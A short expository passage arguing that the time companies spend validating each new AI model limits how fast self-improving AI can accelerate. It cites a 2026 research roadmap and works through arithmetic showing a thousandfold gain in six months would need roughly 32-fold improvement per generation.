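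Companies still have to check that each new model works as intended. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the things that could slow self-improvement, and warns that gains over a few generations don't show that acceleration will last. If testing each model takes three months, however quickly AI designs it, companies can test at most two generations in six months. A thousandfold improvement in that time would require each generation to be about 32 times better than the last.
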